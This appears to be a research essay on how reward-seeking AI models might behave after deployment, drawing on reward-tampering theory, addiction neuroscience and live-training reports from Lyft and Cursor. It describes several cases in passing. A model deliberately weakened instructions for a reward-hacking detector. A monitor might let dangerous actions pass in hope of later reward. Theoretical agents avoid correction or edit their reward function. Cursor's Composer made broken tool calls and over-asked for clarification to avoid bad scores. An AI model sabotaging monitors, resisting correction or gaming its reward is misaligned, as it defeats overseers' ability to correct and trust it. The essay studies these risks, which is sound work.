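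Alex Mallen, in his Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, says it is ambiguous how such a model would behave in deployment. He thinks it may well act as though it were still in training, which he calls conditioning on being in training. It would work out what would earn reward if the present episode counted, and ignore the possibility that it doesn't.

RL may produce this tendency because a model that relaxes whenever it believes it has been released will sometimes be wrong during training and lose reward that a model that never relaxes would keep. But Mallen notes that this pressure may be weak. If nothing in training ever looks as convincing as real use, a tendency to relax when certain of being released never affects the model's score, so training doesn't remove it.

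RL also discourages a reward-seeker from misbehaving on purpose to get the developer to pick its conversation for training. The developer would presumably give the misbehaviour a low score, and the resulting update would make it less likely. Training favours actions that score well if the developer trains on the episode, but it does not reward getting the episode into the training data.

The effect of uncertainty depends on what the model seeks besides reward. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that its developer will score this interaction and train on it, and let ΔR be the extra reward for behaving as the grader favors. A model that seeks only reward expects to gain p × ΔR from behaving that way, which is positive for any p above zero, so it behaves the same way at p = 0.9 and at p = 0.0001.

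Now suppose the model also has a weak wish to be honest with its user, and pleasing the grader would require a lie. If v is the value it places on honesty here, on the same scale as ΔR, it seeks reward only when

p × ΔR > v

With ΔR = 1 and v = 0.05, the model stays honest unless it thinks the probability p that training will follow is above 5%. A model with the same wish that conditions on being in training leaves out p, so it compares 1 with 0.05 and lies every time.

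| Model's estimate of p | Wants only reward | Also values honesty and takes p into account | Also values honesty but acts as if in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Seeks reward | Seeks reward | Seeks reward |
| 10% | Seeks reward | Seeks reward | Seeks reward |
| 1% | Seeks reward | Stays honest | Seeks reward |
| 0 | No preference | Stays honest | Seeks reward |

The model that takes p into account has the same weights throughout, and its preference for honesty is only a twentieth as strong as its preference for reward. The preference for honesty would almost never show in training, where p is high, but it could determine what the model does after release. A weak bad motive could also take over this way. Mallen expects that a model with some good values might do more useful safety research once it believes nobody will retrain it, whereas a model with a slight desire for power might become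 more dangerous.

When there is no chance of reward (p = 0), a model that wants only reward has no basis for choosing what to do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published in May 2026, describes its behaviour in that case as "quite underdetermined". It might carry on as if in training or fall back on other motives. It might also start to reflect on what it wants, with results that are hard to predict. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research thinks a reward-seeker in unfamiliar conditions could behave very badly, but could also behave perfectly well if it asks what a good reward model would reward if there were one. People rarely face this problem, because someone whose job stops paying still has other motives, such as hunger and boredom.

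A released model may still have a grader even when no training can follow. OpenAI, in its account of the o3 experiment, counts a monitor that checks a deployed model as a grader. Such a monitor may block a command or report a conversation without anyone changing the weights. A model that learned to satisfy whatever checked its work would still have the monitor to satisfy.

### How often conversations become training data

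For a consumer chatbot, p is usually above zero. Under its late 2025 terms, OpenAI could train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. By then, Anthropic had begun asking consumer users to choose whether it could train on their conversations. Neither company trained by default on data from business customers or from programmers who built products on its models. A model working inside a company's systems therefore has more reason to expect no training than one helping a member of the public with a letter.

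A developer that has permission to train on a conversation won't necessarily use it. Developers don't generally publish what share of conversations they use, or how they use them. They may train the model to imitate the best answers, turn common requests into new exercises, or train a reward model on users' ratings. Only some of these uses involve scoring the model's own answer and reinforcing it. If a developer stored a billion conversations and scored ten million of them, p, the chance that a given conversation is scored, would be 1%. That is below the 5% threshold in the example, but the threshold wouldn't matter to a model that wanted only reward. p could be much higher in products that developers retrain rapidly on live use, such as Cursor's coding agent.

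Developers often use conversations with this year's model to train next year's, so the weights that change may also belong to another model. Whether a reward-seeker would care depends on whose reward it wants. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a March 2026 essay that Mallen co-wrote, distinguishes two kinds. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that reinforces its present actions, so it has little reason to influence a successor's training. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger self, such as every copy with the same weights or even every model with the same name, so it would have a reason to influence how the developer trains the next version.

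The essay gives arguments for both. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI system by one name, as though it were a single individual, which could lead a model to identify with all its copies. In one experiment, researchers asked a model trained to reward hack to write instructions for a program that detects reward hacking. The model deliberately made the instructions weak, although nobody would use the program on that episode. The essay treats this as limited evidence because researchers had built the model specifically to hack.

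However, RL penalises a model for caring about other episodes when episodes affect one another. Suppose a developer rewards a model for admitting that it cheated in an earlier episode. A model that hides the cheating so that the developer won't prevent it in future earns less reward in the later episode. Training may then teach the model to care only about the current episode, or to hide its wider aims until training ends.

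The essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeking model would care only about the current episode. The remaining 45% covers models that would care about reward in other episodes, with 25% for those that protect their aims from training and 20% for those that don't. Meinke suspects that the usual way of running agents increases this interest in other episodes, because an agent that delegates parts of a job to copies of itself does better if it treats their success as its own.

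### Reward that arrives long afterwards

An interaction that earns no reward today may still earn some later. A developer could wait six months to see whether a program still works, or a year to see whether a forecast came true, and then train on the result. It could also give a provisional score immediately and revise it as more evidence arrived. Late scores are useful because they measure results that nobody can check at the time of the interaction.

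Redwood Research suggests a way to use distant outcomes even with a model that seeks only immediate reward. Suppose the model forecasts a company's sales a year ahead. The developer scores January's forecast against February's, February's against March's, and so on, then scores the last one against the actual sales. Each score arrives within a month, but the whole chain depends on the final outcome.

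Late reward raises p. Imagine that a developer keeps its records for five years, and that in any one month there is a 0.2% chance that it will score a particular conversation and train on it. Over 60 months the total chance is

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 0.11

The model in the example would ignore a 0.2% chance, but 11% is well above its threshold. If the model valued a late reward at 40% of an immediate one, p × ΔR would fall to about 0.045 and it would stay honest. How much a model discounts the future could therefore matter as much as how often its developer trains on old records.

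An expectation of distant reward also resists extinction. If a model expects its reward in a year, a month without reward is no evidence against that expectation. A rat pressing a lever, by contrast, expects less after each press that brings no pellet, because a pellet should have come by then.

Late reward might also come from someone other than the developer. Redwood Research considers an AI system that gains control of its own training. It could search old records and reward the episodes that had helped it, using almost none of its resources. A second model monitoring the first might foresee this reward and let a dangerous action pass. Mallen thinks it is plausible but quite uncertain that models would respond to such remote incentives, which they may not even have been told about.

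In his essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen suggests that developers might delete a monitor's records so that nobody can later train on them. Developers could still correct the monitor's mistakes by running it again on the same material. Redwood Research also describes a way to teach a model to respond only to its developer's incentives. The developer would train several copies in identical-looking situations, using reward functions that different people designed, and release only the copy trained on the developer's own reward function.

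### Testing a model that expects no training

Extending Højmark and colleagues' method could help show how a reward-seeker behaves once it expects no reward. Researchers could measure the grader gap again, this time teaching half of the copies that the developer will train on their work, and the other half that the developer will delete the records without scoring them. Both halves would also have to believe that no monitor was watching, since a monitor can serve as a grader.

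If the gap were 40 percentage points in both halves, the model would be acting as though it were always in training. If it fell from 40 points to 5, the model would be acting on its other motives when it couldn't get reward. The researchers could then give further copies a stated chance of training, such as 50%, 10% or 1%. The chance at which the gap fell sharply would be an estimate of v ÷ ΔR, the strength of the other motives relative to the wish for reward. If the gap did fall sharply, developers might be able to reduce reward-seeking on certain work by firmly promising not to train on it. They would first need to find out which motives had replaced it.

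All this depends on the model believing what it is told, as does Mallen's test with a sealed computer. Redwood Research recommends that developers build up a record of honest statements about reward, at least in a part of the prompt reserved for trustworthy information.

A model that doubted the promise would go on pleasing the grader, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it ignored the odds of training. Research on human habits has a similar problem, because a weak devaluation can make a sensible choice look like a habit. De Wit and colleagues guarded against this by asking their students to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that the disconnected wrist was safe. Gera and colleagues gave participants five seconds in a cave full of gold, where each piece cost 10 units to pick up and was worth 15 only if the warehouse had room. People collected much less after hearing that the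 warehouse was full.

A similar check is harder to design for a model. A reward-seeker may give whatever answer it thinks the question is meant to elicit. Watching its choices may not help either, because a model that acts as if in training will pursue reward even when it fully believes none is coming. A tester could ask it to predict whether the developer will train on another user's conversation under the same terms, and score the prediction for accuracy. The model could then earn its reward only by reporting what it believed about the promise, and its own conversation would not be at stake.

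## Whether continued reward draws a learner towards reward itself

Decades of reward could shape people's motives in two opposite ways. Each reward may strengthen their attachment to whatever brought it, so that someone of sixty cares more about family, work or a football club than someone of twenty. Or they may gradually learn that all these things lead to reward, and look for a more direct way to get it. An AI system that keeps learning after release might grow more devoted to its work if the first effect is stronger, but would be more likely than a frozen system to become a reward-seeker if the second is.

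### Rats and patients with a direct route to reward

In 1953 James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief electric shocks to the brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the part of an open field where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), and many researchers then let rats stimulate their own brains.

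*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box with a pedal that sends current to an electrode in a rat's brain. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current on and the electrode at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, they learned to press within a minute or two and reached 5,000 to 7,000 presses an hour.

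Olds checked that this was more than a twitch caused by the current. He had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal, and by the end of the test they ran as fast as other hungry rats ran for food. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet before they could get more stimulation. They tolerated far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

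Some of these rats hardly stopped. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to the same rate. But this depended on where the electrode was. A rat with its electrode further forward in the brain pressed about 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

The rats' behaviour changed when they gained access to the reward signal, and long exposure to reward does not explain the change. They had been getting reward from food all their lives, but a few presses of a pedal were enough to change what they did. After that, their rates of pressing stayed level for as many days or months as Olds tested them.

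It is also unclear whether the rats wanted reward itself. The current reinforced pressing the pedal, just as food reinforces whatever an animal did to get it. Because the pedal provided nothing but the current, a rat that wanted to press the pedal would behave exactly like one that wanted reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that doctors have seen similar effects in patients with electrodes in their brains. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. There are only a few such reports, all about people who were already ill. They show that a person can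 respond to direct access to reward roughly as Olds's rats did, but not how many people would.

### How many drug users become dependent

Drugs give a better idea of the numbers, because millions of people have tried them. *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) analysed interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. It counted people as dependent if they had ever shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to stop, for a month or more, or repeatedly over a longer period. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) later used a larger survey to estimate how the risk of dependence builds up after first use. The last two columns of this table show its results, as quoted by Drug Policy Facts.

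| Drug | Americans who had tried it | Users who had become dependent by the interview | Users dependent within ten years | Users dependent at some time in their lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | no estimate | no estimate |

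Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it, although over a lifetime most people who try tobacco do. Even among heroin users in one survey, about three in four had not become dependent. That figure is probably too high, because the survey missed people in institutions and users who had died. It is also uncertain, because the survey included few heroin users.

The last two columns show how the risk of dependence changes with time. About 70% of the lifetime risk from cocaine falls in the first ten years, so most people who aren't dependent by then never become so. For smoking, less than a quarter of the risk falls in the first decade, and it goes on accumulating long afterwards. One possible reason is the number of rewards. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and takes ten puffs from each gets 73,000 doses of nicotine a year.

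However, a person can be dependent without making reward their main goal. A failed attempt to stop counts towards a diagnosis of dependence, and someone who has tried to stop evidently wanted something else more, at least at the time.

The survey also shows that nearly 84% of respondents had never tried cocaine and 98.5% had never tried heroin. Some of them will have refused because they could foresee what the drug would do to them. Turner explains such refusals by people's wish to protect what they already care about. Others never had the chance, or worried about the price or the police. The figures do not separate these groups, so they give only an upper limit on how many people refused because they foresaw the drug's effects.

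People give up pleasure for other ends in ordinary life too. They fast for religious reasons, go on hunger strike, and spend years nursing a parent who no longer recognises them. Someone who thinks everyone is really after reward can reply that these people get pride or relief from guilt in return. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to rule out this reply in 1974 by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, including the feeling of having done something worthwhile. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they already lived in such a machine, only about half chose to leave. Part of our reluctance to plug in may therefore be attachment to the life we know, which a long life would strengthen.

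### What dopamine drugs do to people with Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells. Doctors treat it with drugs such as dopamine agonists, which replace some of dopamine's effects by acting directly on the brain's dopamine receptors. In some patients, these drugs also cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

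Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, estimated that about 46% of the patients they followed developed an impulse control disorder within five years. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists* reports that the figure was 51.5% among patients who had taken agonists and 12.4% among those who never had. Risk rose with both dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually cleared up after patients stopped the drugs. Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, but the dose effect and the recovery both suggest that the agonists were responsible.

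Other counts are lower. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, cites a survey of over 3,000 patients in which 14% had a disorder. A survey of who is affected at one time finds fewer people than a study that counts everyone affected over five years.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that more reward signal, for longer, makes people pursue reward, because most of these patients became more attached to particular things, such as roulette, food or shoes, rather than to dopamine. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 23.2% of patients reported binge eating, 15.1% compulsive shopping and 14.7% "hobbyism", meaning compulsive absorption in a hobby, such as taking clocks apart every night.

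A smaller group came closer to seeking the signal itself. In the same survey, 9.4% of patients said they took their Parkinson's medication compulsively. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes patients who crave the medicine even when they have no trouble moving. These patients had a pill they could recognise as the source of the effect, which the gamblers either lacked or had not noticed.

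The comparison with a trained network is loose in any case. The review *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* says the mechanism is still not well understood and also involves the brain's systems for inhibiting actions. The drugs may weaken self-control as well as alter what patients learn. And since the disorders fade when treatment stops, much of the effect seems to depend on the drug's presence rather than on lasting changes like those training makes to weights.

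### Wanting, liking and the learning signal

"Seeking reward" can mean at least three things in a person, and the evidence about drugs is hard to interpret without separating them. Liking is the pleasure of getting something. Wanting is the pull towards it. The learning signal is whatever changes the brain so that a behaviour becomes more or less likely.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that wanting can change while liking stays the same. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats still licked their lips at sugar but would not go and get food, and would have starved if they had not been fed by hand. Stimulating the hypothalamus in other rats made them eat more, but they showed no more pleasure at the taste. Berridge and Terry Robinson later proposed that addictive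 drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so that people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more, or even less.

If that is right, addiction is poor evidence that people come to seek pleasure. Olds's rats pressed a pedal 5,000 times an hour, which shows only that they wanted to press it, and they may not have enjoyed it either.

The learning signal can differ from both. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), simulated agents that learned from a mixture of the task's reward and two comparisons:

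f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − A)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the reward the agent expected from its action, and A is the level of reward it aspires to. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. The middle term compares r with Q, so it is a prediction error and shrinks as the agent comes to expect the reward.

Agents with this mixed signal learned faster than agents that learned from r alone. They also collected more of the task's reward in a wide range of settings, especially when rewards were rare or kept changing, but they did badly when their aspirations rose too high or when many options were nearly alike. By the researchers' measure, they were less happy than the agents that learned from r alone.

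The simulation also suggests that, over a long life under reward, an agent gets used to what it has and receives a weaker signal from it, which prompts it to try other actions. Continued reward could then weaken its attachment to a familiar activity without making it more interested in reward.

### Reward as evidence about value

De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May, that the learning signal gives the mind evidence about what is worth pursuing. In textbook RL, reward updates the agent and is also what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in people, the signal that updates the mind is not what they try to maximise.

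He compares reward with sight. Light on the retina helps you judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not your retina. He proposes that the burst of reward from a meal similarly helps the mind estimate what he calls basic value, which is what the mind aims at. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. It need not match anything in the world, so a man who lived for holiness would be optimising for his estimate of holiness even if holiness did not exist.

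De Font-Reaulx prefers this to two simpler views. The first is that people seek the innate signals that food, sex and safety produce, and pursue science and love only to get more of those signals. He objects that the ideal life would then consist of pressing a button, whereas we regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it when we think about it. The second is that reward is the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children do well. But people have to learn such goals, and if learning needs a target, it is hard to see how they learned the first one.

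On de Font-Reaulx's account, an agent that understood where its signals came from would not wirehead. Wireheading would be like holding a photograph of a mountain in front of your eyes in order to live near one. More years of reward would also improve the agent's estimates of value, as long as the signals were accurate on average, which they may not be. His example is someone for whom basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. That person's estimate would end up wrong however long they learned from the signal alone.

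The comparison with sight helps to explain addiction better than de Font-Reaulx's own remarks do. He says that we can discount an optical illusion once we know its source. That is true of our judgement, but the illusion usually still looks the same. Two lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after you measure them. Similarly, a smoker may know that nicotine is misleading evidence and still want the next cigarette.

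His proposal is much less reliable as a guide to AI. It describes how an agent would behave if it treated reward as evidence of something else, but nothing in the policy-gradient update makes a network do that. Evolution could have made people treat reward this way, but nobody has shown that training on a grader's scores would make a network do so.

### Agents that can change their own reward function

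Everitt and colleagues analysed the same question in agents whose workings are fully specified. These agents can alter the program that computes their reward, because it is part of the world they act in. The researchers found that whether an agent has a reason to do so depends on how it scores its plans.

Consider an agent with 100 steps left. Each step spent on a task pays 1. The agent could instead use one step, which pays nothing, to edit its reward function so that everything pays 10 from then on, including sitting still. A standard RL agent scores each future step by the reward function it will have at that step:

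Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. Working throughout scores 100, and editing scores 99 × 10, or 990, so the agent edits. An agent of the other kind scores every future step by the function it has now, Θₖ:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The learner's current reward function gives value only to finished tasks, so sitting still is worth nothing by that function, even if an edit would later reward it. How strongly the learner objects to such an edit depends on what it expects to do afterwards.

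| How the agent scores its plans | Score for working | Score for editing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have at each step | 100 | 990 | Edits |
| By its present function, expecting to sit still after the edit | 100 | 0 | Works |
| By its present function, assuming it would go on working | 100 | 99 | Works |

All three agents can predict that the edit will bring high reward, but only the first treats that as a reason to make it. The agent in the last row declines only because editing would waste a step. If the edit took no time, that agent would have no preference.

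The agent that foresees its own change resembles a person who turns down heroin to keep caring about their children. The foresight that stops it from tampering with its reward function can also lead it to avoid correction, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects this mistake if the agent visits. The standard agent edits the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that foresees its own change stays away from the user and keeps collecting rocks, because diamonds are worthless under its present function. The agent that ignores how its later choices will change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

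Expecting a longer future makes the edit more attractive to the standard agent and less attractive to the other kind of planner. If the edit took 50 steps, the standard agent would gain from it only with at least 56 steps left, and each further step would add to its gain. An agent that scores plans by its present reward function and expects to do nothing after the edit would lose one more task with each extra step.

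These results assume that the agent's reward function doesn't affect the world directly. If others could inspect the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that learn while in use, and left for later work the details of systems that first collect data and then train on it.

### The argument from testing where reward comes from

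Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable enough agent would probably learn to tamper with its reward, even if its designers gave it a perfect measure of success. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarises their main example. A magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

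The agent's reward may match the number on the box or the number the camera records. Its experience fits both explanations, because the two numbers have always been the same so far. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. When it does, it gets a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, and concludes that its reward depends on what the camera records. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera records and stop anyone from interfering.

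In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind this argument. The agent must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of an experiment. It must not start out strongly biased towards the explanation of its reward that its designers prefer. It must give up little by experimenting. Gaining enough power to secure the reward must be possible, and the agent must be able to beat people who try to stop it.

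Cohen accepts that some of these can fail. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than a theory about computers on planet Earth, so the program would never test that theory. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that avoids unfamiliar plans because it assumes they will go badly.

How far ahead the agent looks matters a great deal. Suppose the box usually shows 0.5 and the agent gives the camera explanation a 1% chance. A test costs it one reward of 0.5. If the camera does decide, the agent can gain an extra 0.5 on every later step, supposing that holding up the paper costs nothing more. With n rewards left, the test is worth making when

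0.01 × 0.5 × (n − 1) > 0.5

This holds once n is above 101. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards expects to gain 0.02 from the test, so it leaves the camera alone, while one that cares about the next 10,000 expects to gain about 50.

Cohen's reply to Turner relies on agents learning after deployment. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each. It can do that only by treating some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to fake whatever it observes. Cohen adds that agents that see no reward after deployment will be less useful for some kinds of work.

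The experiment with the paper would fail for a frozen model that receives no reward, because after holding up a 1 it would get no reward to show which explanation was right. The argument can still apply in part, because some observations within a conversation serve the same purpose as reward. Cohen's example is an assistant that learns what is wanted from hearing a user say its answer was perfect. A coding agent may treat a passing test in the same way, and it can often edit the test.

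Cohen and de Font-Reaulx both describe reward as evidence, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what it is evidence of. Cohen's agent is trying to learn what produces the observations it counts as reward, so producing a reward with a piece of paper settles the question. De Font-Reaulx's agent is trying to learn what is valuable, and a reward it produced that way is no evidence of value.

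Everitt and colleagues describe an artificial version of de Font-Reaulx's agent, which tries to satisfy the user's real preferences and uses feedback only to learn what they are. It would have no reason to fake the feedback. But the designers have to specify how feedback relates to those preferences, because the agent never observes the preferences and so can't learn the relationship from its data. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it should have accepted, and more reward would not fix the mistake, however long the agent kept learning.

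### Why length of life decides so little

The longer a learner lives under reward, the more chances it has to find a direct route to the reward signal. If the chance of finding one were 1% a year, it would be about 10% over ten years and 45% over sixty. Whether the learner then uses the route depends on whether it can foresee the consequences and how it judges them. Olds's rats had such a route and, as far as anyone can tell, did not foresee how pressing the lever would affect the rest of their lives. People have more foresight and usually judge the future by what they care about now, but smoking shows that wanting can override that judgement.

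An AI system could have any combination of these features. A developer can limit access by keeping the grader and its records out of the system's reach, and can limit how far ahead the system is rewarded for planning. The way the system scores its plans is harder to control. Everitt and colleagues could write the scoring rule into their agents, but a language model acquires whatever rule it has through training, and its developer cannot yet simply look it up. Keeping such a model in training would give it more opportunities to reach the reward signal, but no one would learn from this whether it would count a higher score as success.

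## What happened when AI systems were trained on live use

Several companies have continued to train AI systems with reward while customers used them. Reports on these systems are the most direct evidence so far of how continued reward affects a deployed AI system, but most come from the companies themselves and cover months rather than decades.

### Lyft's driver matching and Cursor's autocomplete

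Lyft's system works much like the learner with four buttons. Every few seconds it gathers the waiting riders and free drivers in a city and decides who will pick up whom. Always sending the nearest driver can leave whole districts short of cars, so the system also estimates how much a free driver at each place and time can expect to earn from then on. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give the rule that corrects the estimate after each match:

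V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the driver's place and time before the trip, s′ is the place and time after it, r is the fare and d is the length of the trip. Suppose the system values a free driver at $100 at the airport and $90 downtown, and a trip from the airport to downtown pays $30. Ignoring the discount γ, the error is 30 + 90 − 100, or $20, and with α at 0.1 the airport estimate rises to $102. A driver who waits earns nothing, so every four seconds of waiting lowers the estimate a little, which is an example of extinction.

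Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off across whole regions for a month. It could not give the system to only half of its riders, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. With the system on, requests that Lyft could not match to a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated that the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

Lyft's system chooses matches using V, a prediction of reward in dollars, so it represents reward and pursues it by design. However, it cannot set its own reward directly, because it can only match drivers with riders, and no match lets it rewrite a fare. Lyft also kept the estimates in a form its engineers could read, and decided against deep neural networks because they were not transparent enough for such an important job.

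Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, is a neural network, and Cursor trains it with a policy gradient. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

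Training therefore favours making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it handles at least 25 million in that time.

The Tab model produced by this training made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and Tab would mainly have learned when not to make a suggestion.

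Jackson and his co-authors presume that the network has learned to represent the chance that a programmer will accept a suggestion, or at least whether that chance exceeds the threshold. Even if they are right, this would not make Tab a reward-seeker, because a good autocomplete has to predict what a programmer wants to type next, and predicting acceptance is nearly the same task.

The simplified reward could also teach Tab to favour easy suggestions over more useful ones. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time would earn 0.70 on average, while a useful ten-line function that they accept half the time would earn 0.25. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in its own coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub realised that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to count how many of the accepted characters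 programmers kept. The reward Cursor actually uses accounts for the size of a suggestion.

### How Composer learns from its users

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended live training to its coding agent, Composer. Cursor records how programmers respond to Composer's work and turns those responses into reward. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about something the model produced. Each five-hour cycle can change all of the weights and ends with tests that include Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor holds back a new version if it does significantly worse than the last.

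Reward from live use is harder to learn from than reward in a simulation. In simulated training, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reinforce the attempts that beat the average, but a live request gets only one attempt. If a programmer is annoyed, the answer may have been poor or the request impossible, and Cursor can separate the two only by averaging over very large batches.

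Live training also can't build a model from nothing. Cassano points out that people would stop using a bad model and so stop giving it feedback. Composer therefore went through pretraining and simulated RL before any user's reaction affected it. If it did turn out to seek reward, that tendency could easily have come from the earlier training. A child, by contrast, learns from real-world reward from birth, and its parents keep feeding it however badly it does.

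Cursor tested the method by giving some users a version of Composer 1.5 trained this way and comparing their results with other users'. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays in responding fell by 10.3%. These figures are the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably overlap with what the reward counts, so they are good evidence that training raised the reward but weaker evidence that Composer's code got better.

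### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer calls tools to take actions such as reading a file or running a command, and a call in the wrong format fails. Cursor at first discarded cases with invalid calls before computing an update, a natural way to treat apparently corrupt data. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The policy gradient explains how this can happen. Suppose that on one kind of hard task, a proper attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and that success earns 1 and failure −1. A proper attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call counts as 0 because Cursor throws it away. If Composer makes a broken call with probability q, the average push towards broken calls is proportional to

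q(1 − q)(0 − (−0.6)) = 0.6q(1 − q)

Training makes proper attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though no update reinforces them directly. On easy tasks, a proper attempt earns more than 0 on average, so training makes proper attempts more likely and broken calls less likely.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for trying, so the push towards it becomes −0.4q(1 − q).

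The second trick was to put off risky edits by asking the programmer to clarify the request. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a risky edit could bring a bad score, while Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer's rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

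Tab's reward has a similar structure, since showing nothing earns 0 and a rejected suggestion earns less than 0. Tab also learned to make fewer suggestions, and Cursor presented the 21% drop as an improvement. The same kind of learning was a reward hack in the other product because Cursor did not want fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores its data, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, they say, while real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report.

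Cursor's examples only partly support this. Users did run into the broken calls, but Cursor's data processing discarded those cases. Monitoring caught the drop in editing, but it works in simulations too. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's tools found hacks in simulated exercises where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one exercise, the model worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

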